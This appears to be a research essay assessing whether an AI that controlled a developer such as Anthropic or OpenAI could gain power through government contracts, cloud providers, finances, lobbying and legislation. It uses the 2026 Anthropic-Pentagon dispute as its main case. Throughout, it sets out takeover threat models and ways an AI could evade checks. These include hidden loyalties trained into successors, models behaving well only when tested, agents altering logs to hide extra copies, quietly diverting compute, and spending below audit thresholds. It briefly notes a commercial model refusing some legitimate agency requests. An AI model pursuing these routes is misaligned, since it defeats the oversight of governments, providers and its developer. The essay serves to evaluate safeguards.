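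The department has a portal called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August, ChatGPT after months of security testing. The portal is still fairly basic. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that users could not build agents on it or connect it to their email. The same official could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription.

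Civil departments buy AI too. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and OpenAI and Google made similar offers. By early 2026 Claude's users included the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

France has relied more on a French developer, Mistral. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces run Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. An AI that controlled an American developer would have no direct way into that system, though one that controlled Mistral might.

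### What a person still has to do

An AI in control of a supplier could give senior officials slanted advice, but the officials would still have to give the orders themselves. Some officials already insist that staff use AI. One told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

The contracts also cover advice about AI itself. The Intercept quotes a clause under which the companies provide "risk forecasting", or predictions of the dangers their own future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the reasoning behind this dubious. If an AI controlled the developer, it would help write the warnings the government receives about it. Officials could ignore those warnings or ask someone else, but few people outside the companies have seen their newest models.

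A second possibility is that a model summarises intelligence or drafts a regulation, and a civil servant has to sign it. As in Aghion and Tirole's account of formal and real authority, the person who signs may decide very little. Intelligence summaries seem especially risky. An analyst who reads ten pages about 10,000 intercepted messages can check the messages that the model cites, but can't easily check the ones it leaves out. The specialists in the 86% trial, by contrast, had all their data in front of them.

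In military planning, the step left to humans is usually approving an attack. Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and that the military says humans make the final decisions. This is a real safeguard if they have time to think. In a hypothetical case where a model proposes 1,000 targets and one officer has ten hours to review them, the officer would have 36 seconds for each.

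An AI that controlled enough armed drones in flight could use force without persuading anybody to do it, though people would still have to arm, fuel and launch the drones. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a contest for software to control autonomous drones. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that xAI was the only leading developer to enter a bid of its own. OpenAI's part was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions, without controlling drones or selecting targets. None of the known contracts comes close to giving a model control of a military force.

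A government's dependence on an AI supplier is a less dramatic risk and probably a more likely one. If a department could not work without the supplier, its officials would hesitate to investigate it or cancel its contract, even if the AI never influenced any particular decision. A minister might still have to approve the contract's renewal, but would feel strong pressure to do so if they expected hospitals or air defences to fail without the AI.

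### Secret loyalty

Any of this would be more dangerous if the model appeared to serve its users but covertly advanced another person's interests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, calls this a "secret loyalty".

The main concern is a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or a government, staging a coup. A chief executive might have a few trusted engineers train a hidden loyalty into a model. If that model then did most of the work of building its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and they could end up in military systems. A coup can succeed with only a few military units if the others stand aside. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project's story follows much the same plan.

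If the hidden interest were the AI's own, it could arise by accident in training, without anyone planting it. It would then be harder to investigate, because there might be no conspirator to confess and no suspicious order in the company's records. But the company's leaders would want to find it. Unlike a chief executive with secretly loyal AIs, who would obstruct an audit, they would have every reason to pay for one, as long as the AIs had not already taken over the auditing.

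An AI would also face some difficulties that a human plotter would not. Goals that arise by accident may differ from one model to the next, so an AI's successor might not share its plan, whereas a human plotter can tell a model exactly whom to obey. Soldiers may obey a usurper who holds an office they recognise, but an AI holds no office. Until machines could replace the soldiers, it would need a human figurehead or would have to disguise its orders as those of the usual commanders.

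### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best evidence of how a government treats a supplier it no longer trusts comes from 2026. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to put it to "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. The department thought that the government should make military decisions and that no supplier should be able to veto them.

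Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. That second threat treated Claude as essential, which conflicted with labelling its maker a security risk.

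Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. The same day, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March. Two days later, his department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

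Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) summarises her view that the law concerns suppliers who might manipulate a product, not a contractor that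 openly enforces its own terms.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, but other agencies may buy it.

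### What the dispute says about dependence

The government could cut off Anthropic, and parts of it did so almost at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within a week. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. An AI that relied on these contracts for influence would have lost most of that influence in a few days, at least in the civil departments.

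The military took longer. By 10 September, 189 days after the removal order and past the 180 days allowed, it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The rest was still on Claude, even though the department had formally declared Claude's developer a security risk and the developer was willing to help it leave.

Michael told Vincent that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". Officials' behaviour also suggests that they found Claude hard to give up. Hegseth demanded that Anthropic keep supplying the department for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. In April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new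 model, although Trump had ordered every agency to stop using the company's technology.

All of this happened because Anthropic refused openly. An AI that wanted influence over the government would presumably have accepted the contract. The Pentagon has also shown that it prefers models that do as they are told. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The military has good reasons for this, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is not much use to an army. But it means that the government is selecting for apparent obedience, and a secretly disloyal model could be very obedient until its disobedience would matter.

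The two rulings would also have different effects if officials suspected that an AI controlled a developer. The appeals court gave the Pentagon wide freedom to exclude a supplier based on a prediction of what its models might do. Lin wanted some concrete basis for suspecting covert sabotage, and an AI that hid well would leave none. Her approach gives companies important protection from political punishment, and she noted that the department could always choose another supplier in the ordinary way. But if other courts followed her, the supply-chain law she considered would be harder to use against a hidden AI.

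### Would the safeguards hold?

An AI in control of a developer would have much less power over a model on a classified network than over an ordinary chatbot. In March, Michael argued that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped this argument, and Lin found that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The installed model therefore could not report secrets to the company or receive new orders, so any plan would have to be trained into it before deployment. *Sleeper Agents* showed that this is possible in principle, but the plan would have to anticipate a great deal.

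This protection covers only systems that the government isolates. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The ability to fix a model that a civil agency is using also lets a developer make it worse.

Anthropic also cannot update an installed model piece by piece and has to train a new one to replace it. Constantin reports that in June, Trump barred suppliers from disabling or modifying models that the military depends on unless the government approves. This would prevent an AI at the company from changing a model in the middle of a war. It would also delay the company's staff if they discovered that an installed model was disloyal, because they would have to convince the Pentagon to switch it off.

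The government's remaining worry in court was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Before approving each new model, the department and its cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of people and other models. These tests, like those that business customers run, would probably miss misbehaviour that appeared only in rare circumstances. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that many defence suppliers could introduce unwanted functions through updates "without detection".

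Replacing models frequently may help, because an AI would have to get every new version past the testers to keep its hold. Suppose that each round of testing independently has a 30% chance of catching a disloyal model. One model would pass 70% of the time, but six in a row would all pass only 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of the time. The rounds might not be independent, however. If the models could recognise a test and behave well during it, six rounds might be no better than one.

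Having several suppliers is probably the most useful of these safeguards, and the dispute with Anthropic has pushed the Pentagon towards it. If one model recommended an attack and two models from other companies did not, someone would at least ask why. But the Pentagon may not compare models this way. Michael said that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, and that each model has strengths "depending on the mission". If the Pentagon picks the most suitable model for each mission, a disloyal model could still be the only one used on a mission, though having other suppliers would make it easier to replace once someone noticed the problem.

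These safeguards make it unlikely that an AI could use today's contracts to control the American military, but they depend on habits that could weaken. Officials want agents that can work inside their email, and people who have watched a model give good advice for years will probably check it less. In *AI 2027*, this is largely how the AI gains influence over the government.

### Would one state be enough?

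An AI with influence over the Pentagon would still have to contend with other parts of government. Congress controls the money, the states have their own police and courts, and in this dispute a federal judge blocked orders from the President and the Secretary of War. A model that all three branches of government used would face less opposition, which is a reason to be uneasy about agreements to supply them all.

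Even if an AI completely controlled the American state, much of the world would remain outside its control. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States accounted for about 37% of the world's military spending in 2024, far more than any other country but less than all the others combined. Russia and China also have nuclear weapons. An AI could not safely attack either of them, partly because a nuclear war might destroy the data centres, power stations and chip factories it would need.

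The United States can exert a lot of power abroad without using force. In June its government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. A government under an AI's influence could similarly cut off foreign companies that depended on other American models, or restrict chip sales to a country that was investigating the AI. Some countries would give way. Others would rely more on their own suppliers, as France has done, and open threats would give them another reason to do so quickly.

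China is the hardest case, since it has its own developers and the means to resist pressure. The AI would need to gain a similar hold there through another company's models, or make a deal with an AI that already had one. The Chinese government might also notice that its rival's policy had started to serve someone else's interests, and it would have the motive and the intelligence services to find out whose.

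## Do cloud providers extend an AI developer's reach or limit it?

An AI in control of OpenAI or Anthropic would run mostly on machines rented from cloud providers. These companies could extend the AI's reach by running the developer's models on more machines and offering them to more customers, but they could also shut the machines off.

### Who owns the machines

OpenAI owns very little hardware. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) puts the company's capital spending at $46 million a quarter. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX that much every 12 hours once SpaceX delivers all the promised capacity.

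Anthropic's contract terms are easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI has no public filing. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle, and it can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) gives the minimums as of November. OpenAI's Microsoft figures come from Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*, and its Amazon figures come from index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*.

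| Developer | Provider | Size of the deal | The provider's other ties to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | Supplies OpenAI's Stargate project |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Owned 27% in October 2025; has a licence to the models |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion, plus $100 billion over eight years | Agreed to invest up to $50 billion; sells the models |
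| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Investor, rival and customer |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Rival |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Investor, rival and customer |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor, rival and customer |

Google, Meta and SpaceX run their own data centres. In a filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting part of the same site to Anthropic. A company that owns data centres can also rent more. AIStockWire, for example, lists Meta as the fourth-largest buyer of computing contracts.

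Anthropic is also moving towards sites dedicated to its own use. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings while Anthropic leases the equipment. This makes Anthropic less dependent on its rivals, but outsiders would still run the sites.

### What the AI would gain from the providers

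A developer that runs a model on several clouds has to put the weights on each of them. Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns work to different suppliers' chips, mainly to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. An AI that controlled this software could move its work between providers faster than their staff could arrange a joint response. If one provider suspended the account, copies elsewhere would keep running, though the owner of each data center could still switch off the copies there.

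The providers might also keep a model in use after its developer had closed. Under terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. If OpenAI closed, Microsoft could presumably keep offering the models, even if they had picked up hidden goals in training. The AI would then survive in a weaker position, having lost its researchers, its money and its ability to train a successor. Microsoft would probably withdraw the models if it knew why OpenAI had closed.

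Selling through cloud providers' platforms gives the AI more reach. Claude is available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to Sacra, so a bank that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude without taking on a new supplier. OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in an April memo that the company's partnership with Microsoft was limiting its reach among business customers, and OpenAI has since gained the right to sell on any cloud.

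The AI would have less control over these sales than over its own chatbot, at least where the provider runs the servers. It might be unable to rewrite the standing instructions or read the conversations, so it would have to train any slant into the weights beforehand, as with the models on the Pentagon's classified networks. As the intermediary, the provider could also replace the developer's model with a rival's.

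Shared engineering work might give the AI a more durable way to extend its reach. OpenAI has announced that it is working with Microsoft on new chips, data centres and cybersecurity. If OpenAI used its agents for much of its share of the security work, they could leave a lasting weakness in tools that protect Microsoft's other customers. There is no public evidence of an AI attempting this, and the announcement doesn't reveal how much access either company's staff have to the other's systems.

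### What a provider can see and do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) examines whether cloud providers could help governments regulate AI. It rates cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible", because providers control both the hardware and the software that grants access to it, and they already do this. Amazon's standard customer agreement, which ConductAtlas reproduces, lets Amazon suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if the customer's use poses a security risk to others. A customer as large as Anthropic has probably negotiated its own terms, which may make suspension harder.

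The provider's staff also take orders from the provider, so an AI that had won over every manager at the developer would still have no authority over the people who run the data center.

Knowing when to act is much harder for those people. Heim and colleagues found that providers know which hardware a customer uses and for how many hours, since they need this information for billing, and that customers can hardly falsify it. Providers also measure power consumption and network traffic. They normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their systems to prevent it.

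In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used basic measurements, such as a chip's temperature and power draw, to tell whether it was training a model. Their method was nearly always right about ordinary work but considerably less reliable on the hardest disguised cases.

Knowing that an AI developer is training a model would not help a cloud provider much in detecting a problem, because AI developers train models all the time. Training a misaligned successor looks the same on a power meter as training the model the company intended. A rogue deployment would look like a customer using chips it had paid for.

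The provider's records could still be very useful to someone inside the developer. If AI agents altered the developer's own logs to hide extra copies of themselves, the provider's records would still show that the chips were busy, and an employee who compared the two might notice the difference. The agents could not edit the provider's records without also breaking into the provider.

Encryption could either reduce or improve a cloud provider's ability to see what an AI developer is doing. Heim and colleagues discuss "confidential computing", in which special hardware hides code and data from the provider while the chips process them. The same hardware might let a customer prove certain facts about its work, such as what kind of data it had trained on, without revealing the rest. In 2024 this still needed technical development. An AI in control of the developer would presumably prefer to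 hide its work without proving anything about it.

### Why a provider might not act

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how a cloud provider can come to suspend a customer's services. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store data from surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services 50 days later, on 25 September. Microsoft (2025) says it relied on its own business records and never opened the customer's content. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft disables cloud services for Israeli intel unit citing surveillance misuse*, the evidence included the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

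So a provider can find enough evidence to act without reading anything private. But aggregoctt's *Microsoft cuts cloud services to Israeli military unit over Palestinian surveillance* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not have known to look without the newspaper's reporting. If an AI kept its activities out of the press, its providers might have no reason to look. The suspension was also limited. SiliconANGLE (2025) cites a *Guardian* report that the unit was already planning to move some of the data to Amazon. An AI developer with four large providers would find such a move easier.

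A provider may also have a lot of money to lose by raising an alarm. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Anthropic. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Announcing that Anthropic's AI was out of control would wipe out much of that revenue and investment gain. An investor would want to know early if something was badly wrong, but it might raise the matter privately and wait for an answer, which would give the AI more time.

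The contracts could add to the delay. If a provider suspended Anthropic without good grounds, the suspension might count as a serious breach and release Anthropic from its minimum payments. The provider's lawyers would therefore want solid evidence before suspending service, and much of it would be in code and data that the provider can't see.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also use Anthropic's models themselves. If an AI had trained a hidden loyalty into Claude, and one of these providers used Claude to help sort security alerts or review unusual accounts, the AI would have loyal copies of Claude at both Anthropic and the provider. There is no public information on how much the providers rely on Claude for such work. Google could at least use its own Gemini models to monitor Anthropic's account.

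Rivalry may be the best reason to expect a cloud provider to notice unusual activity by an AI developer. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs and use that insight to compete with it. A provider that studies a rival's usage for its own advantage is more likely to spot something odd than one that only bills for that usage.

### A request for ten times the capacity

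Suppose an AI-controlled developer with Anthropic's finances suddenly asks for ten times its usual capacity. Its existing contracts would not cover this, so the providers' managers would have to decide whether to sign new ones. They would ask what the capacity was for, and "a much larger model" would be a normal answer. But Google and Microsoft need chips for their own AI, and Anthropic warns in its filing that its suppliers may put their own needs first.

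Financing would be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Ten times as much would be $99 billion a quarter, nearly six times its revenue of $17 billion, so somebody would have to lend or invest the difference. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing and Amazon up to $15 billion, which together would cover about a third of one quarter's spending at that level. The offers come with conditions that include revenue targets and capacity milestones.

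The providers might have to borrow too. Cape Fear Advisors report that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's existing commitments are in arrangements that somebody has a right to end, or that depend on conditions such as a supplier securing finance, facilities or regulatory approval. The suppliers' banks would be able to influence whether these arrangements go ahead, even though they have no contract with the developer.

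Then someone would have to build the data centres. In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale, a British company, about $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions* reports that this capacity should come online in late 2027, and that Google and Microsoft had also discussed buying capacity from Nscale. Even an ordinary order can take more than a year to fill, and one ten times as large would also depend on power companies and chip makers.

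Outsiders would have the least control once the chips were running. Nobody at the provider approves each job, and busy chips would look normal to the provider. The provider could still suspend the account, and it would soon notice a missed payment. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, normally bills monthly but reserves the right to bill more often if it suspects fraud or non-payment.

Managers, lenders and builders could therefore each stop the request, but they would mostly check whether the developer could pay. A developer with a convincing business plan might satisfy all of them, whatever its AI intended to do with the chips.

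An AI would also have little reason to ask for everything at once. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and four quarters of such growth would multiply it almost tenfold. Capacity would grow more slowly than spending, because $5 billion of the third quarter's compute came from short-term deals at much higher prices, and growth may well slow down. But at a company growing this fast, people might order most of the extra capacity for their own reasons. The AI could then take 1% of the capacity without making any request that looked unusual. If capacity had grown tenfold, that 1% would equal a tenth of what the company has today.

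### When the developer owns its data centres

An AI in control of Google, Meta or SpaceX could skip most of these steps. It could switch chips already serving customers to its own work within hours, with no new contract, loan or building. No outside provider would have a separate record of what the chips did. Heim and colleagues wanted rules for cloud providers to cover companies such as Meta for a similar reason, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by treating its computing as internal. These companies still need outsiders for new chips and power, but that gives outsiders little control over the machines already in place.

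Divisions within a large company could partly substitute for an outside provider. An AI that controlled only Google DeepMind would still have to get its chips from other parts of Google, whose managers have their own customers to serve. Those managers would probably notice a large diversion of chips sooner than an outside provider would, because they would be losing capacity. But Google's chief executive could overrule them, and has no such power over managers at an outside provider such as Amazon.

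An AI that controlled all of Google would also control one of Anthropic's main cloud providers. It could delay Anthropic's new capacity, suspend its account or try to copy the model weights on Google's machines. An AI that controlled SpaceX could legally end its contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Either AI could weaken a developer whose models might otherwise help people resist the takeover. Anthropic could shift some work to Amazon and Microsoft, but it might wait a long time for enough chips to replace the lost capacity.

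## What could an AI-controlled company do with money, lobbying and the law?

A developer can also pay people outside computing, such as lobbyists, lawyers and landowners. An AI that controlled the company's decisions could have employees make these payments in good faith. How much it could buy depends on how much money the company has and how much of that is already promised to others.

### How much is free to spend

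Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and a credit line (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It then raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), which brings the total to about $228 billion.

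Anthropic has committed to pay $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is far more than its $228 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. But only $70 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If Anthropic paid that out of its $228 billion, and revenue covered its other costs, it would have about $158 billion left.

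This is a generous estimate, because lenders might refuse the credit and the company will need much of the money for later bills. An AI that expected to have taken over before those bills came due would not care about them.

OpenAI has less money to spare. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, which leaves out pay in shares and some charitable costs. The comparison is rough because the two companies count revenue differently and may also adjust their results differently.

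OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*. It had used $3.7 billion in the first quarter and expected to use $25 billion in all of 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. On those forecasts, it would have about $52 billion left at the end of 2026 and would run out before the end of 2027 unless it raised more. It had also promised cloud providers about $665 billion through 2030.

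Even $158 billion would not pay for a conquest, since it is only about 6% of what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024. But just a thousandth of it would pay 1,000 people $158,000 each for a year's work, and most of them would never need to know what the work was for.

Auditors might not notice spending on that scale. They check whether the accounts are broadly right, and by a common rule of thumb they ignore errors below 0.5% to 1% of revenue. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so even the 0.5% threshold would be $340 million, about twice the cost of those 1,000 people. Auditors are supposed to investigate signs of fraud however small the amount, but genuine invoices from consultants would not look like fraud.

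Auditors have also missed much larger sums. In June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist, after two banks in the Philippines said they had never held the money. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years. The *Financial Times* had been questioning them since 2015, and in 2019 the German financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

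Reporters have also seen OpenAI's audited accounts, which the company had not published when Zitron (2026) drew on them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. So the press and the banks may be better placed than the auditors to catch an AI that moved money out of its developer, though in Wirecard's case it took them five years.

### What a company can do that software cannot

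The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners. A company can own land, hire people, sign contracts, sue, buy other companies and, in the United States, spend money on election campaigns. A computer program can do none of this in its own name. An AI that controlled a developer would not need the human allies Karnofsky describes to rent servers and buy land, because the company's property department could do it.

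Unlike an escaped copy of a model, an AI-controlled company could sue. That right would be especially useful if officials turned against the company. Anthropic used it to get a judge to block President Trump's government-wide ban.

A company can also buy other companies with its own shares instead of cash. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). New shares equal to 5% of that would be worth $75 billion, more than most arms manufacturers are worth. A robotics firm or a chip designer would cost less and attract less attention.

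All this property would still belong to the developer. To keep it after losing control of the company, the AI would have to transfer it to another owner beforehand, and creditors can undo such transfers. If a company goes bankrupt, an American court can take back property the company gave away in the previous two years to cheat its creditors, and state law often extends that period to four years. With hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, Anthropic's suppliers would have good reason to look for such transfers.

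Another reason large purchases are hard to hide is that American companies must notify the competition authorities before most deals above roughly $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days. Rivals, reporters and the other firm's shareholders would also examine the deal. They would mainly ask whether it was fair and whether it harmed competition, and an AI that made a sensible offer for a robotics firm could probably answer both questions.

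### Lobbyists and elections

Lobbying costs very little by comparison. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* puts Anthropic's spending for the first half of the year at $3.53 million, nearly three times as much as a year before. That is about 22 cents for every $1,000 of its revenue.

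An AI could multiply the lobbying budget by ten with little effect on the company's finances. But companies have to report lobbying spending every quarter, and POGO, a watchdog group, published its count of it three weeks after the quarter ended.

The AI industry has spent much more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. These groups spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Of the two main camps, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

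Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the recipient as a nonprofit linked to Public First and reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections.

The largest fight was over a congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores in the June Democratic primary, but this didn't make Congress any friendlier to its views, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

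In November its groups' candidate lost the Senate race in South Carolina, the competitive race on which they had spent the most. Stan counts $4.8 million of their spending there, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million. Most of the Republicans either camp backed in close races also lost. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

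Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on the House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), and the AI groups accounted for only about 2% of that. An AI with $158 billion could have outspent everyone. But the record of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much as the AI groups, suggests that more money would not have solved the problem.

In 2024 Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, took credit for removing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A super PAC can therefore report a high success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

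Campaign money may work better as a threat. A member of Congress who has watched a group spend $8 million against a colleague may vote more carefully, and the group can make the same threat to hundreds of members without spending more. But the threat stops working once the group starts losing races, and at the next election voters can remove anyone the money put in office. An AI would find it hard to build lasting power on campaign money.

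Other people would also see the company's political donations, because super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission and each camp has good reason to publicise the other's activities. Donors can make their money harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes how the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. Reporters found the companies before the election, and a watchdog group alleged that the arrangement broke disclosure rules.

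### The leaked bill

A developer can also draft the law it wants. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

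Under the bill, independent evaluators would test the models and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that developers could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. According to BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026), a federal judge would make the final decision to halt a model, and the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

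Anthropic said the draft contained proposals it had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model.

The draft is a good test of how much access matters. It covers a model that escapes its developer's control, which is the most important case here, but nobody could prove to a judge that a patient AI posed an imminent risk. If such an AI controlled a developer, it would have reason to ask for roughly these terms, and nobody reading the draft could tell whether it came from an AI or from a company protecting its business.

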